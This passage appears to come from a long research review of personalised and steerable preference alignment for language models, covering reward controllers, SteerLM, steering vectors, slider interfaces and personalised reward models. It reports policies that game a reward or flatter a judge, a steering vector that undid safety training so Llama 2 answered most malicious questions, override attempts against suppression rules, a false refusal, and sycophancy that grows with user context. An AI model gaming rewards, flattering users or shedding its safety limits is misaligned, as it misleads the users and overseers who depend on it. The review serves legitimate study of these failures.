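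The experiments are more informative because the researchers ran them with and without a second safeguard, a controller that tracks how much each dimension contributes to the differences between responses. The controller measures the KL divergence between the current shares and those at the start of training. If three dimensions begin with a third each and shift to 60%, 20% and 20%, the divergence is 0.15. At 80%, 10% and 10%, it is 0.46. When the divergence exceeds 0.2, the controller reduces the weight of the dominant dimension and strengthens the KL penalty on the policy.

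These are the AlpacaEval win rates with the larger reward model:

| Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

Normalisation alone didn't prevent overoptimisation. Without the controller, the win rate peaked in the second epoch and then fell by 8 points, the usual pattern for a gold reward under overoptimisation. The win rate stayed near its peak with the controller.

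It isn't clear that the controller worked for the stated reason. Without it, the divergence was only 0.11 at the end of the third epoch, well below the controller's threshold, yet the controlled run was already 3.7 points ahead. The divergence may have briefly risen above 0.2 during training, or part of the gap may be chance variation between runs.

The evidence for resistance also comes from a GPT-4 Turbo judge instead of people. A policy that had learned to flatter or to make convincing errors could keep scoring well with this judge and look stable. The controller can only detect shifts between the reward model's dimensions, so it would miss an exploit that raised all three together. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover a quality the reward model fails to represent, and that normalisation will amplify the reward model's existing biases.

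Their method produces a single policy that users can't adjust. The researchers interpret the three dimensions as something like helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness, but nobody chose or labelled them. The method is meant to make one default harder to exploit, so the twenty who want D would still need another way to get it.

### Choosing and separating the dimensions

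Someone has to decide which named attributes exist. Dong and colleagues left out hate speech and personal information because they always wanted those to be absent. They also suggest restricting who can adjust settings such as toxicity, which a game developer might need for a villain's dialogue but others could misuse. These decisions are sensible, but the model's developer still makes them. Someone who wants D because they have already tried the usual advice on sleep needs an answer that skips it, and turning up verbosity might only give them a longer version of the same advice.

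Changing the setting for one quality can also change others. When Dong and colleagues asked SteerLM for a joke with humour set to 9, it produced one. With humour at 6 or below, it replied that it didn't know any jokes. They describe this as useful for a formal chatbot, but the lower setting made the model unhelpful and its reply false. A better control would have changed the style of the answer while still letting the model follow the instruction.

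Some controls barely change the quality they name. When Wang and colleagues turned up verbosity in a model trained on HelpSteer, the average answer grew from 422 to 1,125 characters, but turning up complexity raised the reading level only from 8.5 to 9.1 school grades. When Dong and colleagues raised the toxicity setting from 0 to 9 on 100 hostile prompts, an automatic toxicity score rose only from 0.063 to 0.104. The verbosity results cover only length, so they don't show whether the short answers were as accurate as the long ones.

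Leakage is likely wherever attributes are correlated in the training data. If nearly all the responses with low verbosity also have low complexity, a model asked for brevity can simplify its language as well. Retraining on more varied responses would help, as would rating short expert answers and long simple ones. Removing an attribute from the labels has side effects too. In Wang and colleagues' tests, removing the helpfulness label raised SteerLM's TruthfulQA score from 0.561 to 0.575. Removing the correctness label made its answers more complex in style and less helpful.

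Each of these methods is least reliable at settings that were rare in training. SteerLM's last step samples only from combinations of attributes that occur in its data, so the model must extrapolate when a user requests an unusual one. In Directional Preference Alignment, the developer chooses which directions to sample during training, and a user can request one that was never sampled. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) proposes generating answers at several directions near the requested one and keeping whichever scores best by the user's weights. This requires generating extra answers for each request, and it depends on a reward model that may be unreliable for unusual answers.

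## Steering a trained model along one dimension

SteerLM and similar methods train a model further so that it responds to controls. A steering vector adds a control to an already trained model by adjusting its activations as it generates text, and leaves its weights unchanged.

### Making a steering vector

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, it represents the token as a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. To make a brevity vector, a developer collects short and detailed responses, records the model's activations for them at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

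v = h̄(short) − h̄(detailed)

Here h̄ is the mean activation over all the tokens in responses of that kind. During generation, the system adds a multiple of this vector to each token's activation hₜ at the same layer:

h̃ₜ = hₜ + αv

The strength α sets how far the activations move, and a negative α moves them in the opposite direction. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for short answers and (1, 2) for detailed ones. The vector is then (2, −1). An activation of (2, 1.5), halfway between the averages, becomes (3, 1) when α is 0.5 and (1, 2) when α is −0.5.

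The vector contains everything that differs between the two sets of responses, so it can include qualities that are merely correlated with the trait, as SteerLM's controls can. Subbiah and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write everyday questions on many subjects, along with instructions to show a trait or avoid it. The model they wanted to steer answered the questions under both kinds of instruction, so that differences in subject matter would mostly cancel. Another model then removed answers that hadn't followed the instruction.

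Developers also choose which layer to use and which activations to average. According to *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), existing methods use the prompt, the response or both, and read either the last token or the average over all tokens.

### Too much strength

A higher steering strength doesn't always produce more of the trait. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. Trait expression typically rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined. Coherence and relevance to the question kept falling as strength increased. The highest setting on a brevity slider might therefore produce broken text instead of the shortest useful answer.

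The right strength is also hard to predict. Bas and Novak expected vectors to work better when the two sets of examples had very different activations, but the correlation across the 50 behaviours was close to zero (−0.045). The right strength also differs between models. Subbiah and colleagues used a strength of 58 in one model and 8 in another, for vectors rescaled to length 1 and applied at the same layer. Developers therefore have to generate responses at several strengths and grade them.

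### What steering saves

A steering vector for a model with 8 billion parameters has about 4,000 numbers, so a developer can store hundreds of them and switch between them with almost no overhead. Making one requires no reinforcement learning or weight updates. In *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) extracted vectors from about 100 pairs of chosen and rejected responses. They report that, at the right steering strength, this method gave better results than DPO on mathematics and programming tests and took much less time.

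These savings come from avoiding retraining, and the model still has to be trained in the first place. Most models in steering studies are chat or instruction-tuned versions that have already had preference training. At a steering strength of zero, they keep the default behavior that RLHF or a similar method produced. At a nonzero strength, the vector moves them away from that default.

Unlike prompting, steering requires access to the model's activations, so users of a closed model can have a slider only if the provider builds one. It also requires a separate search for the layer and strength of each vector.

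Subtracting the activations of rejected responses from those of chosen ones can bring back the problem of pooled votes. With eighty votes for S and twenty for D, the average chosen activation is 0.8S + 0.2D and the average rejected one is 0.2S + 0.8D, so the difference is 0.6(S − D). This vector points towards the majority's answer, and applying it for everyone favours that answer, as a pooled reward model does. La Cava and Tagarelli avoided this problem because their tests had right answers. A developer can avoid it when building a brevity vector by labelling S as short and D as detailed, without recording which one anybody preferred.

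### Learning the vector from pairs

A steering vector made by averaging activations may not change what the model writes. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined an earlier method that takes activations from the letter answering a multiple-choice question. In one example, they gave Llama 2 a question about hiding a discovery of gold from the authorities, supplied the letter for keeping the gold, and added the wealth-seeking vector. The model still advised acting with integrity.

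Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), adjusts the vector until it changes the probabilities of whole responses. It is DPO with the vector in place of the weights and the unsteered model as the reference. For a brevity vector, the loss is

loss(v) = −average of log σ( dβ [ log(π(S | dv) / π(S)) − log(π(D | dv) / π(D)) ] )

π(S | dv) is the probability of S with d times the vector added, and π(S) is its probability without steering. Training picks d at random as 1 or −1. When d is 1, the loss falls if adding the vector makes S more likely relative to D. When d is −1, it falls if subtracting the vector makes D more likely relative to S. One vector therefore learns to work in both directions.

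GPT-4 graded the steered model's answers for power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 1.20 with the vector subtracted, 1.67 without it and 2.38 with it added. Four such vectors barely changed accuracy on general-knowledge questions, which was 45.9% without steering and between 45.4% and 46.0% with it. But a vector can undo safety training. Llama 2 answered none of a set of malicious questions without steering and 73% of them with one of these vectors.

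Wu and colleagues suspected that BiPO's reference held it back. DPO keeps a model close to its starting point, whereas steering often asks for something the model would hardly ever write. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops the comparison with the unsteered model. For a response y⁺ with the trait and a response y⁻ without it, RePS computes a score for steering towards the trait:

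Δ = (w / |y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | steered) − (1 / |y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | steered)

|y| is a response's length in tokens, so a long response isn't penalised just for being long. The weight w is how much lower the log-probability of y⁺ is than that of y⁻ in the unsteered model, with a minimum of 1. If these are −60 and −40, w is 20, so an unlikely response gets more attention. Training also varies the strength at random so that the vector works across a range of settings.

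Unlike BiPO, RePS handles the opposite direction by removing whatever part of each activation points along the vector and training the model in that state to prefer y⁻. This suits a trait like mentioning apple trees, which a response either has or lacks. It could be a limitation for length, because removing brevity isn't the same as steering toward detail.

*Pref-CTRL*, by Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), uses a small network to predict the reward from the model's activations, then adjusts those activations in up to 100 small steps to raise the prediction, instead of using a fixed vector. The results came close to DPO's. With one model, GPT-5.1 preferred *Pref-CTRL*'s answers to the human-preferred reference answers 73.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for DPO. But the method raises a single overall score, so users still can't choose between S and D, and the network introduces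 new errors that the adjustments can exploit.

### Thirty-six traits

Subbiah and colleagues tested whether steering vectors work across many traits and tasks. They made vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme, a formal tone, and short, punchy sentences, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each vector, they looked for the layer and strength that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping coherence at least 75 out of 100.

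Steering toward some traits barely produced them or made the text incoherent, even on the kind of question used to make the vectors. Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone were among the ten most effective traits in both models. Rhyme, screenplay format, question-and-answer format, tweet style, conditional sentences and the third person were among the ten least effective. The researchers suggest that steering works best for traits that affect a whole response and resemble how models already write. Rhyme, for example, matters mainly at the ends of lines, but the vector applies equally to every token.

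Many traits weakened when the same vectors were used for writing summaries and emails, especially summaries. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became stronger. Some of the change may come from the grading, because the two settings had different judges and scales. Still, a developer can't assume that a vector tuned on short questions will work on a user's actual task.

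Combining vectors was harder still. The researchers tried several ways of applying two at once, with these results out of 100:

| Method | Qwen: trait | Qwen: coherence | Llama: trait | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap between the vectors, then add them | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Apply each vector at a different layer | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average the vectors at their tuned strengths | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
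| Rescale to equal length and average, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Rescale to equal length and average, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

With two vectors combined, every method lowered the average trait score by at least 15 points compared with using one vector at a time, and one trait often dominated the other. With four vectors, most methods produced text that showed little or no sign of the requested traits on the writing tasks.

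Part of this decline for the rescaled vectors occurs because averaging divides one strength among them. At a strength of 58, each of two vectors gets 29 and each of four gets 14.5. The researchers say the strength probably needs to rise as vectors are added. That would mean searching for a new strength for every combination a user might choose, and the methods that kept each vector closer to full strength were the ones that lost coherence.

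Cao and colleagues had found the opposite with BiPO. Adding vectors for power-seeking and wealth-seeking together raised both scores above what either vector achieved alone. Those traits are closely related, so each vector probably contained some of the other. A user who wants short, formal and sympathetic answers is asking for less closely related traits.

These results come from two fairly small models and from judges that are themselves language models. Larger models might combine traits better.

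### Sliders for users

Users also need a way to set the steering strength. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Xu et al., 2025) compared three interfaces with an ordinary chatbot in a study of 14 people. The participants chose a gift, planned a trip to Paris, looked for restaurants and picked recipes, using a different chatbot for each task. Each task had one steerable dimension, such as budget versus luxury for the gift.

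SELECT had a slider from −100 to 100. CALIBRATE showed participants two answers generated at different strengths, starting with the two extremes, and moved the strengths towards the one they preferred. It did this two or three times. LEARN estimated from each message how dissatisfied the user was and in which direction they wanted to go, then adjusted the strength to match. In all three, as in the ordinary chatbot, participants could also type what they wanted.

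Before starting, participants rated their own preferences. The table compares these ratings with each chatbot's settings and answers. The error is on the slider's scale.

| Chatbot | Setting on the same side as the stated preference | Average error of the setting | Correlation of answers with the stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELECT | 86% | 27.8 | 0.46 |
| CALIBRATE | 86% | 41.4 | 0.59 |
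| LEARN | 57% | 50.1 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary chatbot | – | – | 0.03 |

Bo and colleagues conclude that steering matched people's preferences better than prompting alone. The evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest, because each correlation treats every message as a separate observation, although the messages come from only 14 conversations. CALIBRATE's answers matched people's preferences best, but the answers had almost no correlation (0.04) with the steering strength it applied, so something other than steering may explain the match. One participant's calibration put him at −75, strongly towards budget, but he then asked for diamond studs and designer options.

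Participants didn't clearly prefer having a slider. They rated SELECT about the same as the ordinary chatbot, and only CALIBRATE scored significantly higher on satisfaction. The researchers also compared the ordinary chatbot with each person's favourite of the three steerable ones, and the favourite won easily. But if all four were equally good and the ratings varied only by chance, the favourite of three would beat the fourth three times out of four. Everyone also used the ordinary chatbot first, so practice could have raised the other chatbots' ratings.

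The interviews are more informative about what people want from a control. Some participants liked using the slider to set a general direction and typing the details. One doubted that he and the chatbot meant the same thing by a word like "luxury", a problem CALIBRATE avoids by showing examples. Several noticed their preferences had changed during the task, which may be why two of the 14 set the slider on the side opposite the preference they had reported.

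In separate tests without participants, a steering setting could also outweigh what the user typed. Bo and colleagues steered five models towards budget or luxury and added a sentence asking for one or the other. The sentence had a significant effect in only one model, which they then chose for the study. A user who forgot that a slider was set to luxury could therefore keep asking for a cheaper gift and keep getting expensive ones.

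### Asking the model to be brief

A user who wants S can type "keep it short". RLHF trains models to follow such requests, and a request needs no vector, tuning or access to activations. It can also specify several qualities at once. This objection is stronger because developers use prompts to make vectors. Subbiah and colleagues got their examples by instructing the model to show each trait, so every vector they made was for something a prompt could already elicit.

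AxBench, a benchmark for steering, provides the most direct comparison. It asks for a response that follows an ordinary instruction and also includes an unrelated concept, such as terms related to apple trees. A judge scores the concept, the instruction and fluency from 0 to 2 and takes their harmonic mean, which punishes a low score on any of them. A response with 1 for the concept and 2 for the others gets 1.5, and a response without the concept gets 0. Wu and colleagues report these scores for four Gemma models:

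| Method | 2B | 9B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Vector trained to predict the next token | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector trained with BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | – | – |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | – | – |

The figures for the two smaller models come from the earlier of two layers tested, where the vectors worked better. RePS beat prompting only on the smallest model. It did far better than BiPO and the difference of means, but on the larger models it barely improved on ordinary next-token training. Most of its improvement over the difference of means therefore came from training the vector, not from the preference objective.

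*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) also describes prompting as a strong baseline that can offer a better trade-off between control and quality. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), steering matched or beat prompting when the target was broad but did much worse when the target was more specific. Some researchers now try to imitate prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), for example, trains interventions to reproduce a successful prompt's effect on the model's activations.

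How well steering works also depends on the kind of trait. Bas and Novak found that steering scored slightly higher than prompting the same model for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100), but much lower for imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which takes knowledge as well as manner. Sycophancy was among the traits that steering amplified most.

Steering has a clearer advantage when somebody tries to override the setting. Wu and colleagues told models to avoid certain content, then had simulated users ask them to ignore that rule. On the largest model, the suppression score was 0.734 with a vector and at most 0.275 with a prompt. Without an attack, prompting suppressed content better. Steering's resistance to overrides is useful to a developer who wants to enforce a limit, but someone who chose short answers for themselves has no reason to override their own setting.

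### Building the control into pretraining

Steering vectors and prompts both try to redirect a model that learned to predict text without any control. *Steerable by Design* adds the control during pretraining. An ordinary model has to infer what kind of text it is writing from the text so far:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, f) × P(f | text)

where f is a feature of the upcoming text and the sum runs over its possible values. Suppose a response would end at this point with a probability of 0.3 if it is meant to be short and 0.05 if it is meant to be detailed. If the text so far makes the model 80% sure that a detailed answer is coming, it ends the response with a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. Whoever writes the prompt can change that 80%. If a separate input specifies "short", the probability is 0.3 whatever the text suggests.

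The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, with such an input. While learning to predict each passage in the training data, the model received a description of it, derived from another model's activations and drawn from 844 groups of features. The part of the network that reads the text can also read the descriptions but can't change them. To make the model rely on the descriptions, the researchers spliced documents together so that the earlier text was a poorer guide to what came next.

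Mancelle-3B was compared with Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size fine-tuned on conversations. Mancelle-3B steered more strongly on AxBench concepts than Pythia did with ordinary prompting, steering vectors or separate fine-tuning for each concept. It also beat a version of Pythia fine-tuned on lists of features and levels in the style of SteerLM. But a version fine-tuned to follow a written instruction about the concept steered more strongly than Mancelle-3B.

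The separate input made more difference under attack. These are the shares of the original concept score that survived when an attacker added text, or optimised numbers standing in for text, to remove the concept:

| Method | Text improved by trial and error | Text from a trained attacker | Optimised numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to follow written instructions | 85% | 69% | 33–42% |
| Fine-tuned in the style of SteerLM | 73% | 82% | 33–42% |
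| Mancelle-3B | 92% | – | 81% |

The trained attacker removed the concept in 2 of the 37 cases where Mancelle-3B had expressed it, compared with 21 of 47 for the model fine-tuned on instructions. An attacker who could directly change activations weakened Mancelle-3B's control about as much as it weakened control under the other methods.

A developer can't add this control to a finished model. The researchers estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computing power as pretraining. They instead repeated a smaller dataset many times, and they blame this repetition for slightly lower scores than Pythia's on most knowledge and programming tests. Mancelle-3B also had only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining, so it isn't clear whether the control would still work after RLHF, which could teach the model to favour S whatever the separate input specified.

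### When a graded control is useful

Prompting is usually enough for choosing between S and D. The user can name the quality, see at once whether the answer is short, and ask again if it isn't. A prompt can also specify an amount, such as "about 150 words", whereas the effect of a steering strength of 0.5 is unknown until someone tests it.

Graded strength is more useful for qualities that are hard to state as an amount, such as slightly more warmth than the default. Bo and colleagues found that, within a safe range, the effect rose almost in proportion to the strength, which is what a slider needs. But AxBench scores each method only at its best strength, so it doesn't test whether the settings in between are reliable. A useful test would ask people for several levels of a quality, compare a slider with phrases such as "a little warmer" and "much warmer", and check accuracy at each level.

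A steering setting can also last longer than an instruction. Subbiah and colleagues cite evidence that models drift from their instructions over long conversations, while a steering vector acts on every token. But an app can also reapply a saved instruction, so steering would have to outperform that simpler method.

Software can adjust a number more easily than it can rewrite a prompt. CALIBRATE relied on this to find a setting based on a few choices the participant made between answers, without asking them to describe what they wanted. That would help someone who would prefer D but doesn't think to ask for it, provided their choices reveal the preference.

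## Conditioning on the individual user

Sliders and prompts only help users who know what they want and ask for it. A personalised reward model learns each person's preferences from their choices. Its score, r(x, y, u), depends on the user u as well as on the prompt x and the response y, so it can rank two responses to the same prompt differently for different people. The training data must record which choices came from the same person, but it doesn't have to include anyone's age, nationality or politics.

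### What a few choices reveal

Suppose 20% of users like detail, the other 80% like brevity, and each type chooses in character 90% of the time. A new user compares a short and a detailed answer and picks the detailed one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this person likes detail is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

A second detailed choice raises the probability to 0.162 / 0.170, or about 95%. If the second choice is short instead, the two choices cancel and the probability returns to 20%.

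If the system then gives each user the kind of answer they more probably like, the number of mistakes falls quickly:

| Choices seen from each user | Users who get the wrong kind of answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 2.8% |

Real users' preferences are harder to infer than in this calculation, which assumes that there are only two types of user, that the developer knows how common each type is, and that a person's taste is the same on every prompt. Someone who wants a detailed answer about insomnia may want only one line about boiling an egg.

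### Variational preference learning

Real preferences don't come in two labelled types, so Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, replace the type with a hidden variable z. This is a list of numbers that describes a user, and training determines what the numbers mean. The choice model is Bradley–Terry with z as an extra input:

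P(a over b | z) = σ(r(x, a, z) − r(x, b, z))

At each training step, the system takes several comparisons made by one person. An encoder network reads them and outputs a probability distribution over z. The system draws a value of z from this distribution, and the reward model uses it to predict the person's choices. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

average of log P(observed choice | z) − KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

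Here q is the encoder's distribution and p is the prior, a fixed starting distribution. The first term favours values of z that predict the choices well. The second discourages q from moving far from p unless the choices justify it, much as the 20% starting figure in the example kept one choice from being decisive.

The encoder outputs a distribution instead of a single guess, so it also indicates how uncertain the system is. Poddar and colleagues use this uncertainty to pick the most informative questions for a new user. A pair on which both types would make the same choice would leave the 20% unchanged, while a choice between S and D moves it to either 69% or about 3%.

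Because comparisons don't fix a common scale, the learned rewards can be much larger for some users than for others, which makes it harder to train one policy for everyone. Poddar and colleagues therefore use a pairwise classifier to keep all users' rewards within the same bounds.

### Shared rewards and personal weights

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, adapt a method from recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what someone will like. They write user i's reward as a weighted sum of B basis rewards that all users share:

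rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(x, y)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. This is scalarisation, except that both the rewards and the weights are learned during training, so nobody has to name the dimensions or set a slider.

Developers start with an existing reward model and replace its single output with B outputs. In the simplest version, they train only this final layer. They fit the basis rewards and every known user's weights together, using the Bradley–Terry loss on each user's choices. They average the loss within each user first, so someone with 500 comparisons counts no more than someone with five. For a new user, they keep the basis rewards fixed and learn only the B weights.

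Suppose the first basis reward scores S 2.2 higher than D, which corresponds to choosing S 90% of the time, and the second scores D higher than S by the same amount. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has a gap of 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76 in favour of S and picks S about 85% of the time. A user with equal weights has no preference.

The published formula for new users has no prior, which matters when a user has made few choices. After a single choice of D, minimizing the loss puts all the weight on the second reward, as if the person certainly liked detail. After one choice of each kind, the weights are equal, although Bayes' rule would bring the estimate back to 20%. A developer could correct this by adding a penalty that pulls a new user's weights towards the average.

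The method also can't represent a preference that no mixture of the basis rewards captures. If none of the basis rewards measures humour, more comparisons from a user who loves jokes won't help unless the developer retrains the basis.

### From a user's reward to an answer

A reward model only scores text, so a developer still has to get the language model to produce high-scoring text for each user. Poddar and colleagues train one policy that takes z as an input. During reinforcement learning, the system samples a prompt and a value of z, the policy generates a response from both, and r(x, y, z) scores the response. For a new user, the encoder converts their comparisons into z, which the policy can use without further training.

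Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, list several alternatives. Training a separate policy for each user is the most direct and the most expensive. Storing a small set of extra weights for each user costs less. Guided decoding leaves a shared policy unchanged and adjusts its choices as it writes, for example by making the probability of each next token proportional to

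π(token | text so far) × exp(r_user(text so far + token) / β)

This requires a score for unfinished text, which a reward model trained on complete answers may judge badly.

Best-of-n sampling with the user's reward model is simpler, but it can't pick an answer the shared policy never writes. If the policy gives D one time in 20, 16 answers will include at least one D 56% of the time. If earlier preference training has made S a million times as likely as D, best-of-16 will almost never find a D, even with a perfect model of the user. Personalising the selection therefore doesn't restore the variety that ordinary RLHF can remove.

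### Accuracy with simulated preferences

Poddar and colleagues report that their reward models outperform existing RLHF approaches by 10–25% on language tasks with conflicting preferences. Bose and colleagues report that their method predicts new users' preferences better than earlier personalised methods. Results from more recent tests are less consistent, partly because the tests differ in whose preferences the models have to predict.

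Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with 20 small scoring components, called experts, and a router that weights each expert according to the prompt. Ordinary training made the experts nearly identical, so the researchers added loss terms that encouraged the router to use few experts on any one prompt but all of them across the dataset, and that discouraged correlation between the experts' scores. To personalise the model, they adjusted only the router. The expert weights depend on both the prompt and the person, so the router could in principle learn that someone wants detail about insomnia but not about eggs.

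They first tested it on RPR, a dataset where the better answer depends on an attribute such as creativity or scientific rigour. With 50 comparisons for each of seven attributes, accuracy rose by 25.81 points to 72.10%. The same design without the extra terms gained 9.57 points and reached 53.47%. An ordinary pooled reward model got 45.15%, which is worse than guessing, because the better answer for a given attribute is often the one most people would reject. Its accuracy was 85.92% on the factual-accuracy comparisons but only 18.52% on those for creativity and originality.

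These preferences are for named qualities, but few people judge every answer by one quality. The researchers also tested five simulated users from a dataset called PersonalLLM, each a different weighting of ten existing reward models. With 50 comparisons per user, the personalised model reached 94.10% accuracy, a gain of 2.47 points. The pooled model already reached 92.40%, so personalisation added little. The version with near-identical experts became slightly less accurate after adaptation.

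*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a reward model that takes example comparisons as input along with the responses it scores, so nothing has to be fitted for a new user. The model outputs a probability that one response is better and a measure of how much evidence supports that probability. On RM-Bench, which covers chat, safety, code and mathematics, its accuracy was 60.5% with one example, 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64, compared with 70.2% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model given no examples.

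The examples made more difference when the researchers reversed the labels. The model then followed the reversed preferences with up to 89% accuracy, which a fixed reward model can't do. When they reversed only some of the labels, the model followed the reversed preference in roughly the same proportion, with an average error of 7.6 percentage points given 64 examples. However, the examples came from general datasets, not from individual users' choices.

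### Accuracy with real users' histories

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a test from 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Every question comes with the user's earlier posts and a list of what that user needs from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet those needs and one to avoid meeting them. Five people rated both kinds of answer as accurate, but for meeting the user's needs, the first kind averaged at least 4.84 out of 5 and the second at most 1.49.

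The most accurate reward model was Gemini 3 Flash, which reached 75.94% accuracy in its best subject. It was given no information about the user, so part of the task must depend on general quality. Raters also found the preferred answers more helpful in general, scoring them 4.89 or above, compared with 4.55 or below for the other answers. When the researchers gave Gemini the list of personal needs, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. The main difficulty is therefore inferring what a user needs, since the model could apply the criteria once it had them.

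Adding a user's raw history to ordinary reward models made them less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained another model to turn the history into a list of the user's likely needs. This restored the lost accuracy and often made the reward models more accurate than they were with no history.

They also trained personalised reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena. With Llama 3.2 3B as the base, variational preference learning did much worse than an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but with Llama 3.1 8B it did better. This table puts those results, averaged over the three subjects, beside the other two studies:

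| Test | Whose preferences | Comparisons from each | Ordinary reward model | Personalised reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, RPR | Seven named attributes | 50 | 45.2% | 72.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, PersonalLLM | Five simulated users | 50 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Hong and colleagues, RM-Bench | Four kinds of task | 64 | 70.2% | 70.8% |
| Ma and colleagues, 3B base | Users with real histories | None, only text about the user | 70.4% | 56.3% |
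| Ma and colleagues, 8B base | Users with real histories | None, only text about the user | 59.2% | 66.6% |

The last two rows aren't a fair test of Poddar and colleagues' method. Each user had only one question, so the encoder had no earlier comparisons to use and relied on a written profile. The ordinary model in those rows wasn't fully impersonal either, since it received some user context, though not the persona summary. Even so, changing the base model altered the ordinary model's accuracy by 11 points, more than the 7 points that personalisation added on the larger base.

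Predicting choices is also easier to test than improving answers. Bose and colleagues point out that the people in an existing dataset aren't available to judge new responses, and that the language models used in their place tend to favour majority tastes. Wang and colleagues trained policies on their adapted rewards for creativity and scientific rigour, then had a language model compare each with a policy trained on the unadapted reward. The adapted policies won 53.0% to 45.5% for creativity and 52.0% to 44.5% for scientific rigour. With 200 prompts in each test, these differences could easily be due to chance.

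A reward model's accuracy on personal preferences also does not reliably predict a better policy. Ma and colleagues used each of six ordinary reward models to train a small policy with PPO, then graded the policies' answers against each user's needs. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best policy. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.37, higher than for two earlier benchmarks but still weak. The researchers turned off the KL penalty, so overoptimisation may explain some of the failures.

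### When a varied group of users helps

Both methods need other people's data to learn the features that a new user's choices are matched against. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) examines when such data is varied enough. Kang assumes the same form of reward as *LoRe*, in which each user's weights multiply a shared set of features, but allows negative weights. Kang measures regret, the reward a user loses when the system's top-ranked response isn't that user's favourite.

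Kang proves that if the users' weights cover every feature direction that could change which response is best, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs, even if the system never experiments deliberately. If the weights don't cover all of these directions, worst-case total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions, for any learner in a broad class.

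Strong disagreement is not enough to satisfy this condition. Suppose responses differ in length and humour, and the eighty people who want S disagree completely about length with the twenty who want D. If none of them cares about humour, their choices contain no information about which answers are funny. This doesn't harm the group, but it would matter to a newcomer who likes jokes. The theorems apply to a fixed set of users and don't measure the harm to newcomers.

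The results also rest on two strong assumptions. The model class must contain the true rewards and be mathematically well behaved, and every user's favourite response must beat the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. The second assumption rules out near-ties, which are common in preference data. It may also explain much of what the paper attributes to diversity. With a fixed margin, a wrong recommendation means that some user's predicted scores are well off, and the error should eventually show up in that user's own choices. Kang's main theorem about learning from a fixed dataset uses only these two assumptions, without the diversity condition, so it is unclear when that condition could fail while both assumptions hold.

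The simulations had ten users and 400,000 interactions, or about 40,000 per user. Regret levelled off within the first half, as the theory predicts. But the online simulation did not include a population without the required diversity, and a real user might provide only ten choices. Kang describes the practical evidence for personalisation as mixed, citing work by Rezk and colleagues in which ordinary methods often matched or beat personalised ones.

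### Sycophancy from knowing the user

Pooling preferences across raters can protect people who would prefer a wrong answer. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the answer that corrects the belief about wine and sleep, and 40 prefer the one that agrees with it. A pooled reward favours the correction for everybody. A personalised reward model can learn who the 40 are and favour agreement for them. Modelling each user more accurately then makes the advice worse for the people who most need correcting.

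Information about a user can have a similar effect without a personalised reward model. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real interactions from 38 users and tested how models behaved when given this context. They measured agreement sycophancy, the tendency to be too affirming, and perspective sycophancy, the tendency to reflect the user's viewpoint.

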